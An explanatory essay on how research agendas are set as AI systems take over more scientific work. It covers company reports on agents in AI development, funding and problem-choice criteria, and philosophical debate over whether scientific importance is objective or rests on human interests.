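# Who Chooses What Science Studies When AI Does the Research

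## What does setting a research agenda involve, and how much of it does AI do now?

A research agenda is the set of questions that a person, a field, a funder or a society has decided to investigate, in order of priority. Money, laboratory space and trained people are limited, so choosing to study one disease means studying another later or never. For most of the history of science, people made these choices and did the research themselves. AI systems now do a growing part of the research, from searching the literature to writing code and proving theorems. Many writers therefore propose that machines carry out research while people decide what is worth investigating and judge which findings matter. Alex Davies, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI for mathematics, imagined such a future in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay the company based on conversations with ten of its researchers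 and engineers. Machines would make the discoveries, and mathematicians would try to understand them and choose the next questions.

### Four decisions

Setting a research agenda involves at least four acts, and different people perform them, often without ever meeting. Liver fibrosis, the scarring process behind 1.4 million deaths from cirrhosis a year, is a convenient example.

Part of setting a research agenda is dividing resources among fields. In the United States, Congress sets the budget of each institute within the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research. Legislators therefore partly decide how much money goes to liver disease and how much to cancer before any scientist writes a proposal. Agency officials then divide the money further. Firms, which pay for most research and development in rich countries, divide their money with future sales in mind,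 and charities consider their donors. Few of these people have a view on which molecule to test, but they determine how many researchers can make a living studying liver disease.

Problem choice is a researcher's or team's decision about which question to work on next. A fibrosis specialist could ask why scarring begins, how to detect it earlier or how to stop it. Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked a narrow version of the last question, whether a drug approved for something else could treat fibrosis. The head of a laboratory usually chooses the problem, though seldom alone. Scientists who review grant applications can block the choice by withholding money, and so can a research manager in a firm.

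Once a research problem has been chosen, someone must rank the possible answers to decide which to test. Peltz picked two drugs based on his reading and decades of expertise. He also gave the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, one of the systems now called AI co-scientists, which proposes, criticises and ranks hypotheses for a user's research goal. It proposed three drugs. According to Google DeepMind, neither of Peltz's choices helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of the system's three blocked fibrosis and promoted cell regeneration. We can't infer much about how often this would happen from five drugs tested in one laboratory and reported by the system's maker. Still, the AI system did work here that a laboratory head would once have done alone, and its choices performed better in the tests.

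Then people judge which results matter, since a drug that works on cells in a dish may not work in patients. Journal referees decide whether the finding deserves publication, other laboratories decide whether to build on it, and a firm or public funder decides whether it justifies a clinical trial. All of them are judging significance, meaning how much a question or finding matters for understanding or for practical ends, and they often disagree about the criteria. Their judgments also influence the next round of funding, because a promising drug is a reason to spend more on liver research the following year.

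Each of these decisions limits the others. Co-Scientist ranked fibrosis drugs because Peltz had asked about them, and he could ask because somebody had paid for a laboratory. Rankings of hypotheses can also influence funding. Google DeepMind asked what would happen if agents proposed the top hypotheses for an entire field, each with a very expensive plan for testing it, and how funders should fit such proposals into a national strategy. Such a list would in effect be a budget request, and whoever accepted it would be dividing resources among fields, even if the software had only ranked hypotheses.

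### Execution and agenda-setting

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes execution, which means carrying out research towards a given goal, from agenda-setting, which means deciding what to find out and why. Much of this debate rests on that distinction. An idea is pursuitworthy if it deserves work now, which is a separate question from whether it is true.

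AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is Khosrowi's main example of execution. Work on it earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists had wanted these structures for decades, and they knew what a correct answer would look like and how they would use it, but experiments were too slow to determine the structures in bulk. Khosrowi argues that machine learning often succeeds under these conditions, when researchers understand the boundaries of the problem and have large, good datasets, but the space of possibilities is too vast to search by experiment and nobody has a strong hunch about where to look. People still choose the question, the class of hypotheses and the kind of outcome they want.

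AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, pursues a goal that a person sets beforehand. The user supplies a problem written as code and a rule for scoring solutions. The system then generates many candidates, keeps those that score highest and uses them to produce the next set. It can repeat this process unattended for as long as the user likes.

Khosrowi contrasts such tools with what he calls predictive discovery and recommender systems, which forecast discoveries or suggest what to investigate. SciMuse, built by Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn, suggests research directions and collaborations to scientists. Entrants in the Science4Cast competition built programs to predict which concepts in AI research, so far unconnected in the literature, scientists would soon bring together. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans used records of who has worked with whom, and on what, to find promising hypotheses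 that scientists would be unlikely to reach unaided. Such systems can inform the choice of what to study, and their forecasts can help make themselves true, for example when a funder moves money towards a topic because it is predicted to grow. Khosrowi regards the adoption of these systems as still largely speculative, but he thinks the ambition behind them deserves scrutiny now.

The line between setting an agenda and executing it is not sharp. Khosrowi places Co-Scientist on the agenda-setting side because it proposes hypotheses to pursue, yet its user supplies the goal, which looks like execution. How much of the agenda such a system sets depends largely on how open the goal is and what people do with the answer. A user who asks for an existing drug that reverses liver fibrosis leaves the system to choose only the molecule, while one who asks for something worth knowing about the liver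 leaves it nearly every choice. If a laboratory has room for three experiments and takes the top three items from the system's list, the list determines what the laboratory studies that season.

### How things stood in late 2026

The most detailed figures on who steers research come from AI companies, which use their own agents (programs built on language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) to develop their next models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can execute clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

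For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the report with that announcement, staff sorted the output of the company's coding agents by type of work. They used a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI, which splits AI development into six phases:

1. Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build: code and datasets.
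4. Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
5. Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
6. Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output, though OpenAI didn't give a figure.

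That finding is weaker than it looks because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words in which language models produce text, and these measure only how much text is produced. A decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while the code for its replacement may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of the output even in a laboratory where agents did all of it. Better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still choose its priorities, pick the ideas and results worth following up, and make the final call on expanding, halting or releasing a system. People could have that authority even if the ideas came from AI.

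The trend in execution is steep. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's main estimates, which cover tasks that researchers handed to agents and the agents finished without intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
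|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Efosa Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code of the kind that runs finished models.

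The interviews in the November report are more relevant to agenda-setting. OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas. If these accounts are right, agents had begun to supply ideas, but people still had the formal power to choose among them.

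Google was more cautious in October. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. It had automated some components, and people remained involved. Their involvement doesn't show who sets the agenda, since an engineer can correct an agent's code without having chosen the project, and a person can choose a project that an agent then codes alone. A month later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the phrase covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's *When AI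 builds itself* uses the term in a stronger sense, for AI that develops its successors without people. The company wrote that it had not reached that point, though it was delegating a growing share of development to AI.

All of these accounts come from companies describing themselves. The companies have reasons to look advanced to investors and in control to regulators, and saying that agents do much of the work while people set the direction serves both purposes. Outside tests are scarcer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which recent models tried to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. At best, they achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The experiment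 covered only one technique, and people set the goal, but the result is consistent with the complaint of OpenAI's researchers that agents are better at carrying out ideas than at coming up with them.

### Why cheap execution makes selection matter more

Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and has twelve plausible ones. If it chose at random, it would still test about eight of the ten best on average. If it had two hundred plausible hypotheses and could still test only ten, choosing at random would reach one of the ten best about once every two years. Nearly all of the value of its work would then depend on how it chooses, even though its skill at the bench is the same.

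Many scientists report a shift in this direction. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists. The survey reached 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with the study's co-leader Mihai Codreanu. Respondents saved nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. But 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of the work. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and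 engineering.

Nearly half of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. These figures are the scientists' own estimates. Many of the hypotheses in a backlog may also be poor. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess their quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

Fields that work entirely on computers escape some of this, since an agent can propose an idea and test it without a laboratory. They still have to ration computing power, and their results have to wait for people to judge them. Thang Luong, who led a Google DeepMind project on automated proof, predicted "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. OpenAI ran into some of this problem in October 2026. A day after releasing a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, it withdrew three manuscripts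 because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reported.

Software could help with the selection too. Codreanu is optimistic about systems that score hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but somebody has to decide how much each should count. One hypothesis may be easy to test but add little to what people know, while another is expensive to test and will probably fail, but would change a field if it succeeded. About half of the surveyed scientists said AI was already nudging their work towards safer projects, and a scoring system that gave most weight to feasibility would push them further in that direction.

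## By what criteria do people judge a scientific problem important?

Scientists, funders and philosophers wrote lists of criteria like Codreanu's long before anyone thought of giving one to a machine. Each author had a particular kind of choice in mind, such as how a referee should judge a paper or how a government should divide a budget, and that choice usually explains what the author left out.

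### Merit inside science and outside it

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described three tests by which scientists judge the merit of one another's work. A contribution has to be plausible, given what scientists already believe. It needs scientific value, which he divided into accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject. It should also be original, and he measured originality by how much the contribution surprises other scientists.

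Strength in one component of scientific value can make up for weakness in another. Polanyi thought that physics studies dull objects but does so with great accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology is less exact but studies more interesting things, living ones. Implausibility is harder to make up for. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire appeared to give it startling amounts of energy. If true, the finding would have been more revolutionary than nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find a fault in the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they lost nothing by ignoring it. He accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, and thought this risk was justified by the need to keep out cranks.

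Polanyi deliberately left practical use out of his tests, because he thought it impossible to steer science towards public welfare. A government that pays for research can't easily leave it out. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wanted a way to choose between fields as different as oceanography and high-energy physics when the state could not pay for everything. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, an essay first published the year before, Weinberg (1964) proposed internal and external criteria. The internal criteria were whether a field was ready for exploitation and whether its scientists were competent. The external criteria were technological merit, social merit and scientific merit, or roughly what a field does for technology, for human welfare and for the rest of science.

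Weinberg called scientific merit an external criterion because specialists nearly always find their own field fascinating. He measured a field's merit by how much it contributed to its neighbours and illuminated them, and high-energy physics did badly on this test. Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, the European laboratory for that subject, replied in *Two open letters* (1964), an exchange with Weinberg. He accepted all three external criteria, and even the sharper definition of scientific merit, but rejected Weinberg's conclusion about high-energy physics, so people who share criteria can evidently still disagree about the ranking.

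Even so, D. Allan Bromley, who had been science adviser to the first President Bush, still presented Weinberg's scheme as the pioneering analysis four decades later, in *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* (Bromley, 2003). But Weinberg was comparing whole fields, so his scheme would be little help to a liver specialist choosing between two experiments.

### Worth pursuing and likely to be true

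Polanyi's physicists ignored Rayleigh's result because they thought it false. That is often a good reason to leave an idea alone, but an idea that is probably false can still be worth testing. A chemist who screens a thousand compounds for an effect on scar tissue expects nearly all of them to fail, and is right to test them anyway. Conversely, a careful count of the pebbles on a beach would produce a true answer that nobody needs. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in the 1970s when he separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. He thought scientists could reasonably work on a young theory that is solving problems quickly, even while an older rival has solved more.

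Pursuitworthiness therefore depends on what success would be worth, what resources the work would take, and what people would learn from a failure, as well as on the probability that the idea is true. It also changes with time, because an idea may not deserve work until somebody builds the instrument that can test it.

In a 2009 essay for young scientists, *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon compared problems on a graph of feasibility against interest, by which he meant how much the answer would add to knowledge. If one problem is both easier and more interesting than another, the scientist drops the other. The remaining problems lie along a curve on which the more interesting ones are harder, and the right choice among them depends on the person. Alon sent new graduate students to the easy end, because early success builds confidence, and thought that a new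 head of a laboratory could take on something harder. He offered no measure of interest, but suggested that scientists ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on Earth, to separate their own curiosity from the wish to impress.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, add a consideration that Polanyi, Weinberg and Alon didn't have on their lists: how many people are already working on the problem. They rate problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the version that the careers charity 80,000 Hours made popular, the three multiply:

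good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves good done per dollar. The last factor is neglectedness. An extra $1 million adds 10% to the resources of a field that spends $10 million, but only 0.1% to those of a field that spends $1 billion. If the other two factors are equal, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

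The formula works better for a problem like malaria, which people can solve by degrees and whose harm they can count in deaths, than for a single conjecture, where half a proof may be worth nothing. It also requires a common unit of good, so a funder comparing malaria with the origin of the universe must first decide how to value both in the same unit, which is the hardest part. A field may also be small because able people tried it and gave up.

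### What happens when most things become feasible

Nearly all these schemes combine a judgement of a problem's value with one of its chance of success. AI could change the chance of success without changing the value. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two equally expensive problems, A and B. Solving A would be worth 100 and solving B would be worth 20, in arbitrary units. The expected value of each is its value multiplied by its chance of success.

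| Problem | Value if solved | Chance without AI | Expected value | Chance with AI | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.95 | 19 |

Without AI, B is narrowly the better choice. With it, A wins by a wide margin, although nobody's opinion of either problem has changed.

A has the higher expected value when its value divided by B's is greater than B's chance divided by A's. Without AI, A has to be worth more than six times as much as B (0.6 ÷ 0.1), but with AI it needs to be worth only about 6% more (0.95 ÷ 0.9). As the two chances get closer, the ranking by expected value becomes the ranking by value.

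This matters most when people disagree. Three members of a grant panel might think A is worth five times, twice, and half as much as B, respectively. Without AI, all three vote for B because none rates A at more than six times B, and they may never find out how much they disagree. With AI, two vote for A and one for B. Mistakes about value also have a larger effect with AI. If the panel overrates A by 30 points, its estimate of the expected value is off by 3 points when the chance of success is 0.1 and by 27 when it is 0.9.

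The example assumes that AI makes hard problems almost as easy as moderate ones, which hasn't generally happened. The best figures come from mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model for the batch of results it released in October 2026, and got results on 372, a little over 9%. About a third of those were less than full solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 each per problem to attempt 68 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. So feasibility still limits what mathematicians can get from AI at that price. But the limit is changing fast. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps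 the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### What mathematicians value

Much of mathematics has no immediate use, so mathematicians have had to say what else makes a problem important. The best-known answer is in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) by the English number theorist G. H. Hardy. He held that a serious theorem connects significant ideas, and that significant ideas are general and deep. He gave an example of a mildly surprising theorem that has neither quality and leads to no further mathematics: 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 is four times 2178, and 9801 is nine times 1089).

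Hardy found depth harder to define. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ones lower down. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers needs little more than the notion of divisibility, so Hardy considered the theorem important but not very deep. Mathematicians needed deeper ideas, from the theory of functions, to work out how densely the primes are spread among the other numbers. Depth in this sense goes with difficulty, though a problem can be difficult without being deep.

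Hardy took some pride in leaving usefulness out of his criteria. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, included useful applications among the 21 qualities that he said can make mathematics good in his 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* Others were depth, beauty, rigour, clear teaching and taste, which he explained as choosing a research goal that is interesting in itself and bears on important questions. He saw no obvious way to rank the 21. What a field needs depends on its condition. One may lack solutions to pressing problems, while another has plenty of results but no theory to organise them. Tao also warned against pursuing one or two qualities at the expense of the rest. Among his imagined examples of a field in decline is one whose members use makeshift methods to solve unrelated problems.

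He accepted such an untidy list because the qualities on it tend to lead to one another. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, which states that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, also contains evenly spaced runs (such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of every length. Endre Szemerédi's intricate proof included a lemma about very large networks that had unexpected uses in several other areas. Hillel Furstenberg then looked for a completely different proof, and his search opened up a new line of research.

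Both Hardy and Tao wrote as mathematicians judging mathematics. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) objects that Tao's approach counts work as good if it has any one of his listed qualities, whatever its effect on society. The paper proposes that good work must also avoid a list of ethical wrongs. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a course that uses Tao's list to show students that beautiful mathematics may serve no useful purpose and can be harmful. A fast method for factoring large numbers would be a good test of these criteria because it would be deep by almost anyone's standard, and whoever had it could break much of the encryption that protects private messages.

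By 2026 Tao was less confident that the qualities would occur together. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argued that solving open problems used to be a fair proxy for the profession's other goals, because people working on a hard problem usually had to invent techniques, train students and write textbooks along the way. An AI system can produce the solution without any of these. He therefore proposed a broader goal, in which mathematicians also verify, explain and absorb a result and work it into the standard theory of the field. A proof that no human can explain would count as incomplete even if a computer had checked it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, took as his motto a remark by the geometer William Thurston that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves.

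OpenAI's October release turned this into a public quarrel. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned it, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the complaint by imagining Hardy making it to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange identities nobody had requested. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the new results, but expected mathematicians who understood the ideas in them to find some. He took this as a reason to keep human understanding central, but noted that AI could be left to do the understanding and applying too. Someone who values understanding only for its uses has little reply to that, unlike someone who values it for its own sake.

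### Counting mentions

If mathematicians can't agree on a definition of importance, one alternative is to count how often papers mention a problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems this way. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI had not mainly resolved conjectures that a single counterexample could refute.

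A paper's mention of a problem can be good evidence that the problem is important. Many papers have proved theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results depend on someone proving it. But papers also mention problems simply because they are well known. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. It is famous, but little other mathematics depends on it. Counting mentions doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of problem. It also favours old problems, problems with catchy names and fields that publish a lot. Training an AI system on citations introduces similar distortions.

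Under the effective altruists' formula, heavy attention to a problem is a reason for a funder to put the next dollar elsewhere. In a related point about software that predicts research trends, Khosrowi says scientists may most need to hear about promising work that nobody is likely to do.

Other rankings rely on judgement. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared problems in pairs, weighing the significance of a solution and its reach across fields, but also the problem's fame. Leech and colleagues counted 90 problems from that list among OpenAI's October results. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the organisation sorted a collection of open problems into tiers of significance by asking mathematicians. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, one of the collection's editors, wrote in his commentary for Epoch AI that tastes vary so widely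 that the most one can hope for is problems that interest at least some mathematicians. Bloom alone picked the 68 problems for the Erdős test from 652, by interest and difficulty. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that he had long hoped modern methods would clear away the more obscure Erdős questions and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

Unlike a count of mentions, expert judgement can apply to a question nobody has discussed yet. In 1936, when Erdős and Pál Turán proposed what became Szemerédi's theorem, such a count would have ranked it at the bottom of any list. Tao credits them with the good taste to pursue the question.

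## Is importance a fact about the world or about human interests?

Saying that Erdős and Turán had good taste implies that they were right about something. It could be a fact about mathematics, in which case their question would have mattered even if nobody had cared about it, or a fact about mathematicians, who turned out to find the question interesting and the answer useful. Philosophers disagree in the same way about science as a whole, and they usually begin with truths that nobody wants to know.

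Some truths are trivial, such as the distance between two grains of sand or the number of pebbles on a beach. A team could measure billions of such distances, but nobody thinks that would be better science than discovering that stars form when huge clouds of hydrogen collapse under gravity. So scientists must want significant truths, not just any truths or as many as possible. The disagreement is over what makes a truth significant.

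### Kitcher's argument

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who was moving away from his earlier views, argued that the importance of a scientific truth always depends on what people care about. He accepted that there is a real world and that scientists discover truths about it, but he denied that the world by itself determines which of those truths are worth discovering.

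He argued by elimination. An objectivist, meaning someone who thinks significance is independent of anyone's interests, has to supply a standard that separates the stars from the sand without mentioning those interests. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, explains why the simpler standards fail, and Kitcher's own case against a grander one completes the argument:

1. A truth might be significant because it leads to further truths. But a truth that only helps people catalogue trivia is trivial too, so the further truths must already be significant, and the objectivist has to explain why.
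2. A discovery might be significant because it brings more truths than its rivals. But almost any discovery brings infinitely many. If two grains are 3 millimetres apart, they are also less than 4 apart, less than 5, and so on. Nobody can weigh one such infinity against another without first deciding that some truths count for more.
3. One body of knowledge might contain everything in another and something extra. The larger one is then better, as everyone can agree, but real choices are hardly ever like this. Knowing how stars form doesn't include knowing how livers scar.
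4. A truth might be significant because it belongs to a complete theory of nature, in which everything follows from a few laws. Kitcher doubted that a complete account of nature is even a coherent ideal. If there were one, the distance between the two grains would have a place in it along with everything else, and the objectivist would need another filter to remove it.

The remaining source of importance is people, who care about some questions because the answers would be useful and about others because they are curious. Kitcher conceded that this was a "commonplace and disappointing" conclusion, but he needed to include curiosity. Without it, only practical questions would matter, and a child staring up at a *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton (Magnus's example) would have no good reason to want to know more about dinosaurs.

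Kitcher's argument by elimination can rule out only the standards he lists, and an objectivist can always propose another. But it does show how hard it is to define importance by counting truths or by combining them into a single theory.

### Maps and significance graphs

Kitcher compared scientific theories to maps. A map of the London Underground distorts distances but gives the order of the stations correctly, while a geological map of London shows clay and gravel and leaves the stations out. Either map can contain mistakes, but facts about London don't determine whether a mapmaker should draw stations or clay. Kitcher (2002) wrote in *The Third Way* that a good map has to conform to the place it represents, but that people's concerns determine what it includes and how accurate it has to be.

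To show how one question can matter because of another, Kitcher used what he called significance graphs. These are diagrams in which arrows connect questions, claims, instruments, techniques and parts of nature, and whatever an arrow points to inherits significance from whatever it comes from. Magnus gives a small example from medicine before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis. Written as two chains, it looks roughly like this:

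- How can people stay healthy? → What causes syphilis? → How does syphilis vary with climate and season?
- How can people stay healthy? → How can doctors treat syphilis? → How does syphilis vary with climate and season?

Physicians studied climate and season because the pattern might give them a clue to the cause or to a treatment. Once researchers had found the bacterium, the arrows to the climate question disappeared and it stopped mattering, although the data were still true. Health, at the start of both chains, doesn't get its significance from anything else in the diagram, but from the fact that people care about it.

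In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Kitcher held that significance came from identifying natural kinds, the groupings that exist in nature whatever people call them, and from finding general principles that unify what scientists know. By 2002 he considered this view suspect. In *Science and the Common Good* (2002), a review of his 2001 book, the philosopher Helen Longino considered the main departure from his earlier views to be his rejection of any single standard of significance.

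Longino wanted Kitcher to go further and accept that the sciences may offer contradictory accounts of the same phenomena. Kitcher rejected this in *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002). Scientists sometimes work with inconsistent theories, as physicists did with Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, but they treat the inconsistency as a problem to solve. He held that all accurate representations are consistent with one another, however many there are. On his view, interests can determine which maps people draw but not whether those maps are accurate.

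### The case for objective importance

The view Kitcher gave up has a lot in its favour. Without the law of gravitation, nobody could explain the tides, the orbits of the planets or the birth of stars, whereas no other explanation depends on the measurement of the two grains of sand. This difference comes from how facts are connected, and it would remain if everyone lost interest in physics. Fundamental laws are also useful to people who want very different things. An artillery officer, a dam builder and an astronomer all use the law of gravitation, so someone could tell that it was important without knowing which of them needed it.

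Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout hold that discovering the structure of the world is valuable in itself. They conclude that physicists had good reason to look for the Higgs boson even if the discovery never proved useful. Magnus complains that they give no argument for this. An objectivist who shows that facts have a structure still has to argue that the structure is worth knowing.

Kitcher thinks the second claim once had a religious defence. According to his *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013), seventeenth-century natural philosophers thought the most significant truths were the general rules that God had imprinted on creation. Without a creator, it is harder to say why the most general truths should matter most. This history explains why objectivism can seem to need no defence, but it doesn't refute objectivism, since people can hold a true belief for a bad reason.

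Generality is also a poor guide to importance in some subjects. In *The Trouble with Scientism*, Kitcher points out that historians have learned the details of the bombing of Dresden without producing a grand theory of history, and that this doesn't make those details any less significant. An objectivist could reply that Dresden has moral importance, not the scientific importance that gravity has, but then a funder would have to weigh more than scientific importance.

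Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, disputes the argument's first step. Anyone would rather know that a man has a daughter and a son than know only that he has a daughter. That preference doesn't show that people want something besides truth, because the longer statement contains more truth. Treanor suspects that the same may be true of the stars and the sand. Each takes one sentence to state, but one sentence can contain more truth than another. If the sentence about stars contains more, someone who wanted only truth would still choose it.

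Treanor claims only to have shown that the usual argument fails, and he seems to be right. To turn his point into a standard of importance, an objectivist would need a way to measure quantities of truth, which he doesn't supply. The obvious measures give odd results. For example, measuring information by the computer storage it fills would favour the sand, because a complete survey of the beach, with the position of every grain, would take up far more storage than a textbook on star formation.

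### Carving nature at its joints

Theodore Sider defends a different kind of objective standard, which he takes from David Lewis. On this view, some properties account for real resemblances between things and for what those things can cause, and a description that uses these properties carves nature at its joints. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" is not such a property. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before, say, 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a science that used "grue" would put those emeralds in the same class as blue sapphires that nobody digs up until 2101. Sider thinks such a science would represent the world badly even if every sentence in it were true.

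Shamik Dasgupta asked why carving at the joints should be valuable. Suppose another community prizes theories that use properties like grue, and has its own word for the merit of such theories. Its members could defend their preference the same way Sider defends his. Dasgupta is content to explain our preference for green over grue by facts about humans, but an objectivist can't do that without giving up objectivity.

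Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, answers that people could give any word another meaning, so that possibility alone proves little. On his view, a claim is objective if it remains true under every meaning that would let its words serve the same purpose. He borrows the example of whether a cocktail of sour apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass is a martini. This isn't an objective matter, because people could have used "martini" more strictly and the word would have served them just as well. The dispute is then about whether "should" would still serve the same purpose among people who concluded that scientists should look for laws about grue.

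Even if Sider is right, he has shown only which concepts scientists should use, and an objectivist about importance must also show which facts are worth finding. Distance is among the best candidates in physics for a joint-carving property, yet the distance between two grains of sand is not worth measuring. The objectivist could add that scientists should look for laws, meaning simple generalisations about such properties. This rules out the distance between the grains, but it also rules out Dresden and much of what a liver specialist wants to know.

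### Different routes to the same mathematics

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently published definitions of what a person could calculate by following rules. Church used a notation for functions, while Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The definitions look nothing alike, but they pick out exactly the same functions, as does a third that grew out of work by Kurt Gödel. This agreement might suggest that Church and Turing discovered the concept rather than invented it, and that any capable mathematician, from anywhere, would have recognised its importance.

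Church and Turing defined computability in different ways, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. This is good evidence that the concept is not an accident of notation. It is weaker evidence that the concept's importance is independent of human interests, because both men were trying to solve the same problem, which David Hilbert had made famous. A better test would need mathematicians who had never encountered Hilbert's question or anyone influenced by it. AI systems trained on human mathematics don't qualify, because if they rank problems as people do, they may have learned the ranking from people.

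Mathematical truth may also do less than it seems to settle what is worth studying. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, defends the view that there is one system of whole numbers but a great many variations on other mathematical structures. If all the variations are equally real, their being real gives a mathematician no reason to study one rather than another. Even within arithmetic, the fact that 8712 is four times its own reversal is as objective as the fact that there are infinitely many primes, but Hardy thought only the second was serious mathematics.

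### Interests choose the topic, and the world does the rest

But Hardy's preference also had a mathematical basis. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, so anyone who wants to understand multiplication will soon need primes. Hardly anyone will need numbers that are multiples of their reversals, because that property depends on writing numbers in base ten. Nobody has to care about whole numbers, but for those who do, mathematics determines which questions about them will be fruitful.

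Kitcher's graphs can accommodate this intermediate view if people choose where the chains begin and the world determines where the arrows lead. Magnus considers Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with pea plants went largely unrecognised until after his death. Nineteenth-century biologists already cared about heredity, so one could say that an arrow ran from heredity to Mendel's peas all along and that they failed to see it. Magnus objects that Kitcher meant his graphs to record what scientists know at the time. A committee that could consult the true graph in advance would already have much of the knowledge that the research was supposed to provide. So we shouldn't expect anyone to have the true graph, but scientists can still guess at parts of it, some better than others, and research taste would then consist largely of guessing the arrows well.

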